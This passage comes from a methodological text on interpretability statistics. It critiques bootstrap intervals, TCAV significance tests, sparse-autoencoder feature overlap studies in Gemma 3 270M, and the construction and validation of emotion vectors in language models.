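| privacy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| censorship | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
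| inequality | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

Separate intervals, computed with the t-distribution, run from 0.78 to 1.00 for the frame and from 0.70 to 0.92 for the sentences. They overlap over most of their length. But every word lost between 0.07 and 0.10, and the interval for the average difference is 0.065 to 0.095. Miller gives the general formula:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

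where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Here $\rho$ is 0.99, and the standard error of the difference is about a tenth of what it would be if the two conditions were independent.

The table treats the concrete words as fixed. To let them vary too, the researcher draws words from both categories, uses the same draw in both conditions, and records the difference between the two AUROCs. Repeating this gives an interval for the difference. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar procedure, resampling vocabulary groups and keeping all the conditions for each group together.

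### Choosing among layers and features

A researcher who computes many confidence intervals should expect some to miss the true value. Bonferroni's correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* applies it to bootstrap intervals by moving the percentiles outwards. It uses the 0.625th and 99.375th percentiles for four models, instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th, and the 0.2083rd and 99.7917th for twelve comparisons.

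Holm's method is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and equally valid. With twelve p-values, the researcher compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which scores sentences on environmental, social and governance topics, uses this method for comparisons across twelve combinations of model and topic.

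Sparse autoencoders make the multiple-testing problem much harder. Testing 16,000 features unrelated to the concept at the 5 percent level would produce about 800 false findings. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.000003. With ten words per category, even a feature that separated all 20 words perfectly would have a permutation p-value of at least 0.000005, so no feature could pass.

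A better test computes the separation for every feature in each shuffle and keeps only the largest value. A feature passes if its real separation exceeds 95 percent of these maximums. Features are often strongly correlated, and this test accounts for that automatically, whereas Bonferroni's correction does not.

The researcher can also choose the layer on one set of words and measure separation on another. With 40 words per category, 20 could be used to fit directions at every layer, ten to choose the layer, and ten to measure separation at that layer only. Features can be chosen and measured on separate words in the same way. If 16,000 useless features had independent, roughly normal scores, the best one on ten words per category would have a d-prime of about 2 on those words, but its d-prime would average 0 on new words.

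Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, select 1,024 autoencoder features by their average difference between the training categories and test a probe on held-out examples. They repeat this with five or ten random splits of the data. The spread across splits shows how much the result depends on the split. But all the splits reuse the same examples, so the spread can't replace a confidence interval that accounts for how the result would vary with new examples.

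### Why the bootstrap fails for overlaps

The bootstrap works for averages because repeated texts and missing texts balance out. They don't balance out for the Jaccard overlap of pooled feature sets, because a second copy of a text adds no new features, while a missing text can remove some.

When ten texts are resampled with replacement, each text has a $0.9^{10} = 0.35$ chance of being left out, so a resample contains 6.5 distinct texts on average. For larger samples, the share of distinct texts is nearly the same, about 63 percent.

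Suppose the two categories have ten texts each and share 40 features, and each of these is active in only one text per category. Another 40 features are exclusive to one category and active in all its texts. The observed overlap is 40/80 = 0.50. In a resample:

- A shared feature remains in each category with probability 0.65, so it remains in both with probability 0.65² = 0.42. On average, 17 shared features are still active in both categories.
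- A shared feature disappears from both with probability 0.35² = 0.12, so about 35 are still active in at least one.
- All 40 exclusive features remain, because they are active in every text of their category.

The overlap in the resamples is therefore centred near 17/(35 + 40) = 0.23. If each text contains four of the shared features, a resample can reach the observed 0.50 only by drawing all ten texts in both categories, which happens about once in eight million resamples. The percentile interval will therefore almost never contain the observed value. One interval in the experiments on Gemma 3 270M likewise missed its estimate, lying entirely below it.

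The bias can also be upward. If the 40 shared features are active in every text and each of the 40 exclusive features is active in only one, the observed overlap is again 0.50, but the resamples centre near 0.61. The researcher can't tell whether the interval is too high or too low without checking how common the features are.

Drawing texts without replacement avoids duplicates. The researcher already does this when repeatedly drawing ten texts from a condition with 140 to compare it with a condition that has only ten. The smaller condition needs an interval too, and one option is to draw a random half of its texts each time. For an average, the spread between random halves matches the standard error of the full sample, and for an overlap it should be roughly right. Each half gives the overlap for five texts, which is 0.14 in the first example, so the other condition also has to use five.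 If the texts share words, the researcher draws words instead.

Another remedy is to correct the bias. The resamples average 0.27 below the observed overlap, so adding 0.27 to both ends of the interval centers it around 0.50 again. This correction is rough because the interval's width still comes from resamples with too few distinct texts. The common BCa correction doesn't work here because it needs some resamples on each side of the observed value.

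The third option is to use a measure that doesn't pool rare features. Weighting features by frequency is not enough with ten texts. In the first example, the weighted overlap still falls from 0.09 to about 0.04 in the resamples. The average overlap between one abstract text and one concrete text doesn't have this bias, and neither does AUROC on held-out texts. The permutation test is still valid for pooled sets, because each shuffle uses every word once.

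### The significance test in TCAV

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is an early method for concept directions, and its significance test has long been influential. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues developed it for image classifiers. To test whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, they train a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for striped images from its activations for random images. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which a small step along this vector would raise the network's score for "zebra".

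Even a random set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues refit the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time against a different random set. They then use a two-sided t-test, with a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. A later version of the test, in *Explaining Explainability* (2024), uses Welch's t-test with a threshold of 0.01 to compare the scores with those of vectors fitted to pairs of random sets.

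Researchers choose the number of refits, and the standard error shrinks as that number grows. If the scores average 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 500 refits give a p-value of 0.03 and 2,000 would give one below 0.0001, even though the extra refits add no new evidence about stripes.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tried the test on concepts that should be irrelevant, such as texture for great white sharks and colour for aprons. TCAV reported a significant effect in every case. They proposed an alternative, RCAV, which takes an actual step along the vector, measures the change in the network's output, and tests significance by shuffling the concept labels. To separate the two changes, they combined each way of scoring with three tests. For textures and sharks, the false positive rates before correction for multiple tests were:

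| Test | TCAV scoring | RCAV scoring |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with uniform random vectors | 80% | 40% |
| Shuffled labels | 60% | 13% |

Pfau and colleagues explain that scores from shuffled labels are not normally distributed and vary more than the t-test assumes. Shuffling helped with both ways of scoring, but TCAV's own scoring was still at 60 percent. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which would fit three textures in five layers, so the 13 percent may be just two results out of fifteen. It is also uncertain whether the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks.

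Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a concept activation vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. Their experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-and-text models agreed. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stops falling as $N$ grows, because some inputs have a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector can flip its sign.

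For a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as is practical. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend splitting the examples into several sets, fitting a vector to each, and averaging the scores.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute the advice to split the examples, because each vector then comes from fewer examples and is noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. They fit one vector to all the examples and replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one, $\Phi(S/\tau)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity for an input and $\tau$ is its standard deviation from uncertainty in the vector. An input whose sensitivity is half a standard deviation above zero counts as 0.69 instead of 1. In their model, which assumes normally distributed sensitivities, a graded score set to match the average from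 splitting had about a third less variance. Splitting still makes sense with the yes-or-no count, since a single vector gives an essentially random answer for inputs with sensitivities near zero.

TCAV refits the direction with different random examples but the same concept images each time. For abstract and concrete words, the equivalent would be redrawing the concrete list 500 times while keeping the same ten abstract words. The resulting spread would not measure how much the direction depends on those ten. To measure that, the researcher redraws the words in both categories, refits the direction, and records its cosine similarity with the original.

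## What happens to separation as context is removed

In experiments published on the forum LessWrong, the independent researcher CharlesL tested the same 20 abstract and concrete words in Gemma 3 270M, moving from tightly controlled prompts to encyclopedia sentences. The measurements only partly support CharlesL's conclusion that the separation is real but weakens in natural text.

### From GPT-2 to Gemma

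The series began with GPT-2. In *Does GPT-2 Represent Controversy*, every prompt had the form "[Thing] is", and this shared wording seemed to cause most of the similarity between activations. After CharlesL subtracted the average activation to remove the common part, the prompts in the last layer appeared to fall into abstract, social topics and concrete, physical ones, rather than the controversial and uncontroversial groups CharlesL was looking for.

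CharlesL then moved to Gemma 3 270M, with an autoencoder of about 16,000 features, and wrote longer prompts with more distinctive wording. With ten prompts per category, the features active for abstract and concrete prompts had a Jaccard overlap of 0.102 at layer 15. Of the four other pairs of categories measured for comparison, social and nonsocial prompts overlapped even less, at 0.083, and formal and informal prompts also separated well. Positive and negative prompts, and animate and inanimate ones, overlapped by 0.28 to 0.29, and CharlesL called these pairs weak.

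Separation also grew with depth. At layer 5, abstract and concrete prompts shared nearly half their active features, and by layer 9 they were mostly separate. CharlesL took this as a sign that the model builds the distinction as it processes the text. But the prompts ended in "is", and in early layers the activation at that word contains little information from the preceding text. Later layers add more, including information about the frame, so prompts with different frames would probably separate with depth whatever their target words were.

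A reader suggested trying other frames, the words alone and sentences from a corpus, and the follow-up study tried all three. The abstract words included "immigration policy", "censorship" and "privacy", and the concrete ones included "limestone", "volcano" and "blood". All the results are for layer 15, and a feature counts as active if its activation is above zero:

| Condition | Texts per category | Token read | Jaccard overlap |
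|---|---|---|---|
| Category-specific frames | 10 | "is" | 0.059 |
| Four generic frames | 10 per frame | target word, "is" or a colon | about 0.17 to 0.24 |
| Bare words | 10 | last token of the word | 0.154 |
| Wikipedia sentences | about 140 | target word | 0.325 |

The overlap doesn't rise or fall steadily with the amount of context. Wikipedia sentences have the most context and the highest overlap, and removing the generic frames to leave bare words slightly lowered the overlap. CharlesL describes the trend as a loss of separation with less control, from 0.059 to 0.325. The two ends of that range fit the description, but the bare words don't, because only the words themselves are uncontrolled and they still overlap more than twice as much as the words in category-specific frames.

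### What the frames contributed

The generic frames were "Limestone is", "Describe limestone:", "Tell me about limestone" and "The concept of limestone". The overlap averaged about 0.20 across these four, more than three times the value for the category-specific frames. CharlesL concludes that the original frames amplified the separation but did not create it. The claim that they did not create it is justified for these 20 words, because both categories used the same generic frames and the remaining difference must come from the words.

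The number of active features suggests how the amplification worked. In the category-specific frames, the ten abstract prompts activated only 90 features, compared with 244 to 288 in the generic frames. If the abstract and concrete sets were equal in size, the categories shared about 10 features in the category-specific frames and roughly 70 to 110 in the generic ones, and the number of features active only for abstract words also rose, from about 80 to between 150 and 200. The category-specific frames therefore reduced the overlap by removing shared features, not by adding features that distinguish the categories. A frame that dominates the activation at the last token would have this effect, because ten prompts with the same frame would activate mostly the same features, and the other category's frame would activate different ones.

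The measure also seems sensitive to small changes in wording. CharlesL describes the follow-up as using the same category-specific frames and words as the earlier study, but the overlap at layer 15 fell from 0.102 to 0.059. One published example had changed from "One of the molecules that makes up limestone is" to "One of the components of limestone is". If such edits caused the drop, a 0.04 difference between two conditions could easily come from the choice of phrase.

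### Features that were stable across frames

CharlesL called a feature biased if its mean activation was at least 50 for one category and at least twice its mean for the other, and robust if it was biased in at least four of the five frames. There were 57 robust concrete features and 18 robust abstract ones. Of these, 33 concrete features and 4 abstract ones were biased in all five frames.

About 70 percent of the robust concrete features had Neuronpedia labels related to the physical world, including biological classification, blood, astronomy, woodwork and mineralogy. The other 30 percent or so seemed to reflect accidents of the word list, such as the feature for the letter m. Among the abstract features, those for problems and for comparison persisted, but others were about topics such as technology or gender. CharlesL estimates that 12 or 13 abstract features and 40 concrete ones would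 remain after removing the accidents.

Even that may be too many, because one word can make a feature count as robust. Suppose a feature activates at 600 on "blood" and 0 on the other nine concrete words. Its mean is 60, so it passes the threshold, and it will pass in every frame because "blood" appears in every frame. The blood feature on CharlesL's list may be like this, in which case it is a stable feature for one concrete thing rather than for concreteness.

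Shuffling the category labels among the 20 words would show how common such features are. If the shuffled groups also had about 57 robust features, the count would not be evidence about concreteness. Requiring a feature to be active on at least five of a category's ten words would also exclude any that depend on a single word.

CharlesL suggests that the imbalance between 57 and 18 features arises because physical objects have fairly fixed properties, while the meaning of abstract words depends more on context. That may be right, but ten concrete words that each had a distinctive feature would produce the same imbalance. The frame "The concept of" might also contribute, since a feature for abstract ideas could respond to the word "concept" in both categories and so lose its bias toward abstract words in that frame.

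### Bare words

The overlap for bare words was low, at 0.154 (interval 0.113 to 0.170), so the model still separates the categories without a frame. CharlesL points out that it doesn't necessarily use the same features as it does with one. The correlation between each feature's bias on bare words and its bias in the full prompts was only 0.211, which means that one explains about 4 percent of the variance in the other.

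The correlation of 0.211 also needs a baseline, because the biases are noisy with only ten words per category, and noise lowers any correlation between them. CharlesL doesn't report how strongly the biases from two generic frames correlate with each other. If that figure were 0.25, removing the frame changed little, but if it were 0.80, removing the frame changed a great deal. The comparison may also have changed one of the targets, since the framed prompts used "immigration policy" and an example of a bare input is "immigration".

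Ten of the 20 words have more than one token. Their correlation was 0.384, compared with 0.080 for the single-token words, although CharlesL had expected the multi-token words to transfer less well. The single-token words include "justice", "bridge" and "trunk", which have several meanings, while multi-token words such as "limestone" and "bioethics" are more specific. CharlesL therefore proposes that a frame narrows an ambiguous word to one meaning, so the model's features for that word change when the frame is removed.

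The number of tokens could also explain the gap. If the inputs lacked an opening marker, only the single-token words were read at the first position, where activations can be nearly the same for every word. That would lower their correlation. The low overlap counts somewhat against this explanation, because nearly identical activations would have given the two categories more features in common. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing single-token words that have one main meaning, such as "kitchen", with single-token words that have several, and including the opening marker in every input.

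### Wikipedia sentences

For the last condition, CharlesL used about 280 Wikipedia sentences containing the target words, and the Jaccard overlap rose to 0.325. CharlesL takes this as evidence that the separation persists because it is well below 0.5, but 0.5 has no special meaning for Jaccard overlap.

Earlier in the study, CharlesL used a different standard, comparing the frames with the two weak pairs. The Wikipedia result fails that standard because its overlap of 0.325 is above the weak pairs' 0.28 to 0.29. But the comparison isn't fair in either direction, because overlap depends on the number of texts, and the weak pairs had ten prompts per category while the Wikipedia condition had about 140 sentences.

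The estimate of 0.325 lies above the interval of 0.264 to 0.315. CharlesL attributes this to the bootstrap's bias but doesn't correct for it. Centring the interval on the estimate gives roughly 0.30 to 0.35.

The change in token position, which CharlesL also warns about, doesn't by itself explain the overlap of 0.325. "Tell me about limestone" and "The concept of limestone" both end in the target word, so their last token falls on that word, as in the Wikipedia condition. Their overlaps were only 0.17 to 0.24. The remaining possible causes are the larger number of texts and the natural context, and the published figures can't separate their effects.

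All 75 robust features were also active in the Wikipedia sentences, which CharlesL considers the strongest result. However, a feature that responded to just 3 percent of sentences would have a more than 99.9 percent chance of being active in at least one of the 280. Each target word accounts for about 5 percent of the sentences on average, so even a feature that responds only to "blood" would almost certainly appear. CharlesL doesn't report how many of the other features were also active. If nearly all of them were, this result doesn't distinguish the robust features from the rest.

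CharlesL also acknowledges not checking whether the features kept their bias. A concrete feature could be active as often in Wikipedia sentences about censorship as in those about limestone and still count as persistent. Comparing each robust feature's mean activation in the abstract and concrete sentences would answer the question without new data.

### What remains of the result

The best evidence in the study comes from the generic frames, which used the same wording and the same number of prompts for both categories. The two categories overlapped less than the two weak pairs did. These 20 words therefore activate different features depending on their category, and the original frames aren't the only reason for the difference.

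It is much less certain that the difference is about abstractness. The abstract words that CharlesL names are mostly about politics and society, and several of the concrete ones are about rocks and the natural world. The earlier study found little overlap between the features for abstract and concrete prompts and those for social and nonsocial ones, which is some evidence against a purely social explanation. But the two comparisons used different prompts, which can activate different features even when the concept is the same. The study also has no comparison with an unrelated pair, such as foods and vehicles, or with two halves of one category.

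Other work makes it plausible that models in this family represent concreteness. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations* trained linear probes on Qwen3 and instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, using human concreteness ratings and balanced sets of prompts. In shallow layers, the probes separated extremely abstract from extremely concrete items with high accuracy, but they did less well on finer distinctions. "Censorship" and "limestone" are probably close to the extremes, so results for them may not extend to less extreme words.

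CharlesL lists further limits: ten words per category, one model, one autoencoder size, and no test of whether the features affect the model's output. CharlesL's plans include removing the robust features, repeating the study in the Pythia models, and balancing the word lists for length, frequency and initial letter. Balanced lists would control for the letter m, but longer lists are needed to deal with features that respond to only one word.

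### Applying a direction from isolated words to sentences

CharlesL measured the overlap separately in each condition and never applied a direction from one condition to another. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) did apply a direction across conditions, but for a different property, which was whether a model successfully reassembles a word from pieces. For example, "table" is normally a single token in Llama-2-7B, but a researcher can enter it as "ta" and "ble". Busigin and Pinter split thousands of single-token words this way and compared the activation at the last piece with the activation for the intact word. They measured success by the cosine similarity between the two at layer 30 of 32.

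This measure also predicted the model's output. For the fifth of split words with the highest similarity, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the lowest fifth.

To find a direction for success, Busigin and Pinter computed the difference of means between the top and bottom fifths at layer 2. They did this once for split words alone and once for split words inside Wikipedia sentences, where they measured success again for every sentence. They tested each direction on words that they had left out of the fit:

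| Direction fitted on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated words | isolated words | 0.94 |
| Words in sentences | words in sentences | 0.97 |
| Isolated words | words in sentences | 0.91 |

With shuffled labels, AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52. The three real comparisons help separate two reasons a direction might fail in natural text. If the probe fitted on sentences also did badly, the information might be missing or hard to read linearly. If only the direction from isolated words did badly, the information would still be there along another direction. Neither problem is serious at layer 2, where the direction from isolated words has an AUROC only 0.06 lower than one fitted on sentences.

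In deeper layers, the direction from isolated words gets steadily worse at classifying words in sentences, while probes fitted on sentences continue to do well. The direction's AUROC fell below 0.7 in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B, and stayed above 0.8 in GPT-J-6B and Gemma 2 2B. At the early layer chosen for each of 12 models, moving from isolated words to sentences lowered AUROC by at most 0.04, with a median of 0.004. Busigin and Pinter explain that at that depth, the activation at the word's last token does not yet contain much information from the preceding sentence, so it still resembles the one for the isolated word.

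That explanation also limits how far the early result generalizes to other concepts. Transfer is easier in a layer that the context has barely affected. A semantic property such as concreteness may be clearest in later layers, as Tikhomirova and Wulff found, but a direction from isolated words may no longer fit there. CharlesL's weak correlation between bare and framed words came from layer 15, the deepest of the four layers in the series, so a similar change of direction could have contributed to it.

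Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60 percent of words, which also makes their AUROC values higher than they would be for all words. If the scores and the measure of success were jointly normal, an AUROC of 0.94 between the outer fifths would correspond to about 0.80 between the top and bottom halves. The method also excludes words that the tokenizer always splits, such as "limestone" in Gemma 3 270M, because they have no intact version for comparison.

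### How context changes a word's activation

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, studied this effect in the earlier language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 by comparing the vectors for the same word in different sentences. The vectors became more specific to their context in the upper layers. On average, a fixed vector for each word explained less than 5 percent of the variance in that word's vectors.

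*Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings* (Bommasani, Davis and Cardie, 2020) compares fixed word vectors made by running a word alone with those made by averaging its vectors over many sentences. Averaging gave better vectors on standard tests of word meaning. Models rarely see a bare word in training and may represent it in an unusual way, so running a word alone does not simply remove interference from its context.

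Context can change most of an activation without hiding a concept. Suppose context adds variation with a total variance of 100, spread evenly over 400 directions. The standard deviation along any one direction is 0.5. If two categories have means 2 apart along a concept direction, the difference between them accounts for about 1 percent of the total variance, but d-prime is 4 and AUROC is 0.998. Separation falls when context adds more variation along the concept direction, for instance if sentences about quarries make every word in them score as more concrete.

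### Categories of words in running text

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, tested transfer with categories of meaning, such as animals, emotions and professions. Instead of fitting a direction, they used only whether each coordinate of an activation is positive or negative. The method has four steps:

1. Run each token in the vocabulary on its own, after the opening marker, and record the sign of every coordinate at one layer.
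2. For a category with 50 example words, find the share of examples for which a coordinate is positive, $p^+$, and the same share for all other tokens, $p^-$.
3. Keep the coordinates for which $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + |p^+ - p^-|)$ is at least 0.75, which means that the two shares differ by at least 50 percentage points.
4. Score any token by the fraction of the kept coordinates that have the sign expected for the category.

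If a coordinate is positive for 90 percent of animal words and 30 percent of other tokens, its value in step 3 is 0.80 and the method keeps it. If the method keeps 40 coordinates for animals and a new token has the expected sign on 34 of them, the token scores 0.85.

Nalagatla and colleagues applied this to 175 categories in four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On isolated tokens, the average AUROC was between 0.998 and 1.000. Those figures include the example words that defined each category, but the average was still 0.990 in Gemma 3 4B with some of the examples held out. They also computed the signs from the models' embedding matrices, before any layer had processed the tokens, and reached 0.995 to 1.000. The isolated test was therefore too easy to show whether the layers had added anything.

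In running text, the average AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.96, over 25,600 tokens. The drop is larger than it looks, because AUROC compresses differences near its ceiling. With normally distributed scores, 0.998 corresponds to a d-prime of 4.1, while 0.96 corresponds to 2.5 and 0.82 to 1.3, so at least a third of the separation is lost. About 58 percent of all coordinates kept the sign they had for the category, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. Nalagatla and colleagues report that the coordinates that flipped had small values and were below the threshold in step 3, which would explain why the coordinates above it still work.

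Each category in this method starts as a list of words, so a high score in running text could come partly from recognising those words. Words with several senses are a stricter test, because the meaning changes while the word stays the same. "Bat" is an animal in a sentence about caves and a piece of equipment in a sentence about baseball. If the animal score at "bat" depended only on the word itself, it would be no higher on average in sentences about caves than in sentences about baseball.

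Nalagatla and colleagues ran this comparison on 40 to 70 cases per model. The score was higher in the matching context in 69 to 83 percent of cases, where chance is 50 percent. With 40 independent cases, a result of 69 percent would have a 95 percent interval of roughly 54 to 81 percent, so the effect could be modest in the weakest model. In the other 17 to 31 percent of cases, the score was higher in the non-matching context, although all of these features had been close to perfect on isolated words.

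A higher animal score at "bat" doesn't prove that the model represents the animal sense of the word, because the cave sentence may mention other animals and attention can carry information about them to the activation at "bat". Replacing "bat" with a neutral word, such as "thing", in both sentences would measure that influence. If the animal score at "thing" rises just as much in the cave sentence, the rise at "bat" reflects the topic of the sentence. If it rises much less, the change at "bat" probably involves the meaning of the word.

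## Testing a direction on natural text

Many concepts don't depend on a particular word. A passage in which someone checks the lock three times before going to bed expresses fear, but no single token in it stands for fear in the way that "limestone" stands for limestone. The researcher therefore scores the passage as a whole, for example by averaging the scores of its tokens, and compares the result with people's judgments of the passage. A fair test has five steps:

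1. Draw passages at random from a corpus, without using the direction or a list of keywords to choose them. A search for "afraid" would find the easiest passages and skip the one about the lock.
2. Write down what counts as expressing the concept. A character may have to feel fear, or it may be enough for the passage to mention it.
3. Have at least two people label the passages without seeing the scores.
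4. Score every passage with the original direction, unchanged.
5. Compare scores with labels over the whole range of scores, keeping the concept as common as it is in the corpus.

### Rare concepts and the cost of labelling

For a given threshold, the rarer a concept is in natural text, the larger the share of flagged passages that are false alarms. Suppose a threshold catches 90 percent of the passages that express fear and flags 5 percent of those that don't. In a test set with equal numbers of each, about 95 percent of the flagged passages express fear. In a corpus of 100,000 passages where only 1 percent express fear, the threshold flags 900 passages that do and 4,950 that don't, so only about 15 percent of the flagged passages express fear. AUROC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common each category is.

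When a concept is rare, labellers also seem to agree more than they do. Two people who each marked 1 percent of the passages at random would agree on about 98 percent of them. The share of passages marked by at least one person that both people marked is more informative.

A random sample of 600 passages from this corpus would contain about six that express fear, which is too few to estimate much. The researcher can instead divide the whole corpus into bands by score, label a random sample from each band, and weight each sample by the size of its band. The labellers shouldn't know which band a passage came from. With invented results, the calculation looks like this:

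| Score band | Passages | Labelled | Labelled as fear | Estimated fear passages in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 600 |
| Next 9% | 9,000 | 200 | 6 | 270 |
| Bottom 90% | 90,000 | 200 | 1 | 450 |

The estimated total is 1,320, so the top band holds about 45 percent of the fear passages. But the estimate of 450 in the bottom band comes from finding one fear passage among 200 labelled. The 95 percent interval for that rate is about 0.01 to 2.75 percent, so the bottom band could hold from about ten to 2,500 fear passages. That uncertainty alone puts the top band's share between 18 and 68 percent. If the researcher labelled 2,000 passages from the bottom band and found ten, the range would narrow to between 35 and 55 percent. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go to low-scoring passages.

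### What the highest-scoring texts hide

Many researchers read only the texts with the highest scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for instance, generates an explanation for each sparse autoencoder feature from the ten sentences that activate it most strongly. Reading only the top texts can reveal false alarms, where an unrelated text scores high, but not misses, where a text expresses the concept but scores low.

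This example uses two invented directions for fear and a corpus of 100,000 passages, of which 1,000 express fear. Direction A responds only to descriptions of racing hearts and shaking hands. It ranks the 200 fear passages with such descriptions above everything else and scores the other 800 no differently from ordinary text. Direction B gives its highest scores to 100 engine patents, followed by all 1,000 fear passages and then the rest of the corpus.

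| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Fear passages among the top 100 | 100 | 0 |
| AUROC over the whole corpus | 0.60 | 0.999 |

Someone who read only the top 100 would keep direction A and reject direction B. That list also shows only the highest-scoring false alarms. To catch half of the 800 fear passages that direction A misses, the researcher would have to lower the threshold until direction A also flagged about half of all ordinary passages, or nearly 50,000.

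*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that explanations of sparse autoencoder features written from the top examples are more concise and specific but miss many of the weaker activations. The paper therefore scores each explanation on ten examples from every tenth of the feature's activation range, plus 100 texts where the feature is inactive. Half the test texts therefore activate the feature, a far higher share than in ordinary text.

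A feature can also respond to less text than its explanation describes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested features on newly generated passages that were meant to activate them. It shows eight features with an interpretability score above 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0. The paper suggests that three of them scored 0 for a technical reason, because the generated passages began with the text meant to activate the feature. The other five look easy to interpret from their top examples but didn't respond to new text of the same kind.

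### One direction in several corpora

The BERT experiments from 2021 are an early warning about relying on top-scoring texts. The neuron whose top sentences were about songs in one corpus and began with dates in another came from these experiments, and it was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four corpora. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences, knowing which corpus each set came from but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or randomly drawn. They disagreed about whether there was a pattern in 8 percent of the sets for neurons, 18 percent of those for random directions and 38 percent of the randomly drawn sets. The annotators were therefore seeing real regularities in the top-scoring sentences, even for random directions that had no meaning.

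Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons, besides annotator error. First, each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be near each other, and therefore similar, whether or not the direction represents anything.

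They also looked for directions that keep their meaning, by checking whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27 percent of the word-neuron pairs in novels, 22.7 percent in one set of Wikipedia passages, and 7.4 percent in both corpora. If the two results were unrelated, about 6 percent of pairs would show the pattern in both. In most of the pairs that did, the frequency changed in the same direction in both corpora, which suggests that a few of the relationships carry over. This test uses the whole range of activations, so it can detect a stable relationship that a list of ten sentences would miss.

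### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

Much recent work on emotion in language models starts from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a study whose first author is Nicholas Sofroniew. An emotion vector is a concept direction for one emotion. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes the method in enough detail to follow it:

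1. Take 171 emotion words and 100 situations, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. For each combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's own model, writes 12 stories about a character who feels that emotion, which gives 205,200 stories.
2. Forbid the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so that the vector can't simply detect the word.
3. Run the stories through the model and average the activations from the 50th token onwards, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
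4. Average the results for each emotion and subtract the average over all 171.
5. Find the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues, and remove them from every vector.

The last two steps amount to

$$v_e = (I - UU^\top)(\mu_e - \bar{\mu})$$

where $\mu_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$, $\bar{\mu}$ is the average over all emotions, and the columns of $U$ are the neutral directions. The method removes as many of these as it takes to explain half the variance in the neutral dialogues. Differences along them are probably unrelated to emotion.

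Every emotion appears in the same 100 situations, so differences between the vectors can't come from the topic. But stories about the same emotion can still share other cues. A model that isn't allowed to write "afraid" is likely to write about pounding hearts, and a vector for fear could end up detecting those descriptions.

Anthropic ran its emotion vectors over a large and varied collection of documents and reported that each was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. This check covers only the highest-scoring texts, so it gives little information about passages that express an emotion but don't activate its vector. A second check used controlled prompts that differ only in a number. As a user's reported dose of Tylenol rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector became less active. A vector that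 only detected emotional words couldn't produce that result, because the words stayed the same.

Testing a direction on natural documents is still worthwhile because the direction can fail the test. According to Hollowell, the Anthropic team also trained a logistic regression probe for a character's long-term emotional state. Its scores on natural documents were very low, and even the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. The team concluded that the probe had overfitted.

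### Replicating the vectors in Gemma

Hollowell repeated the procedure on a version of Gemma 2 27B that was not trained as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones from the same prompts. He read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, though nobody else checked the labels.

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, which is how pleasant they are, and arousal, which is how activated a person feels. Joy and fear differ in valence, while fear and gloom differ mainly in arousal. Hollowell found the two axes along which the 171 vectors vary most and compared each vector's position with human ratings, which were available for 45 of the emotions. He also repeated the analysis with static token embeddings, using the same stories but no layers of the model:

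| Correlation with human ratings | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma, layer 31 of 46 | Gemma, static embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence (first axis) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Arousal (second axis) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

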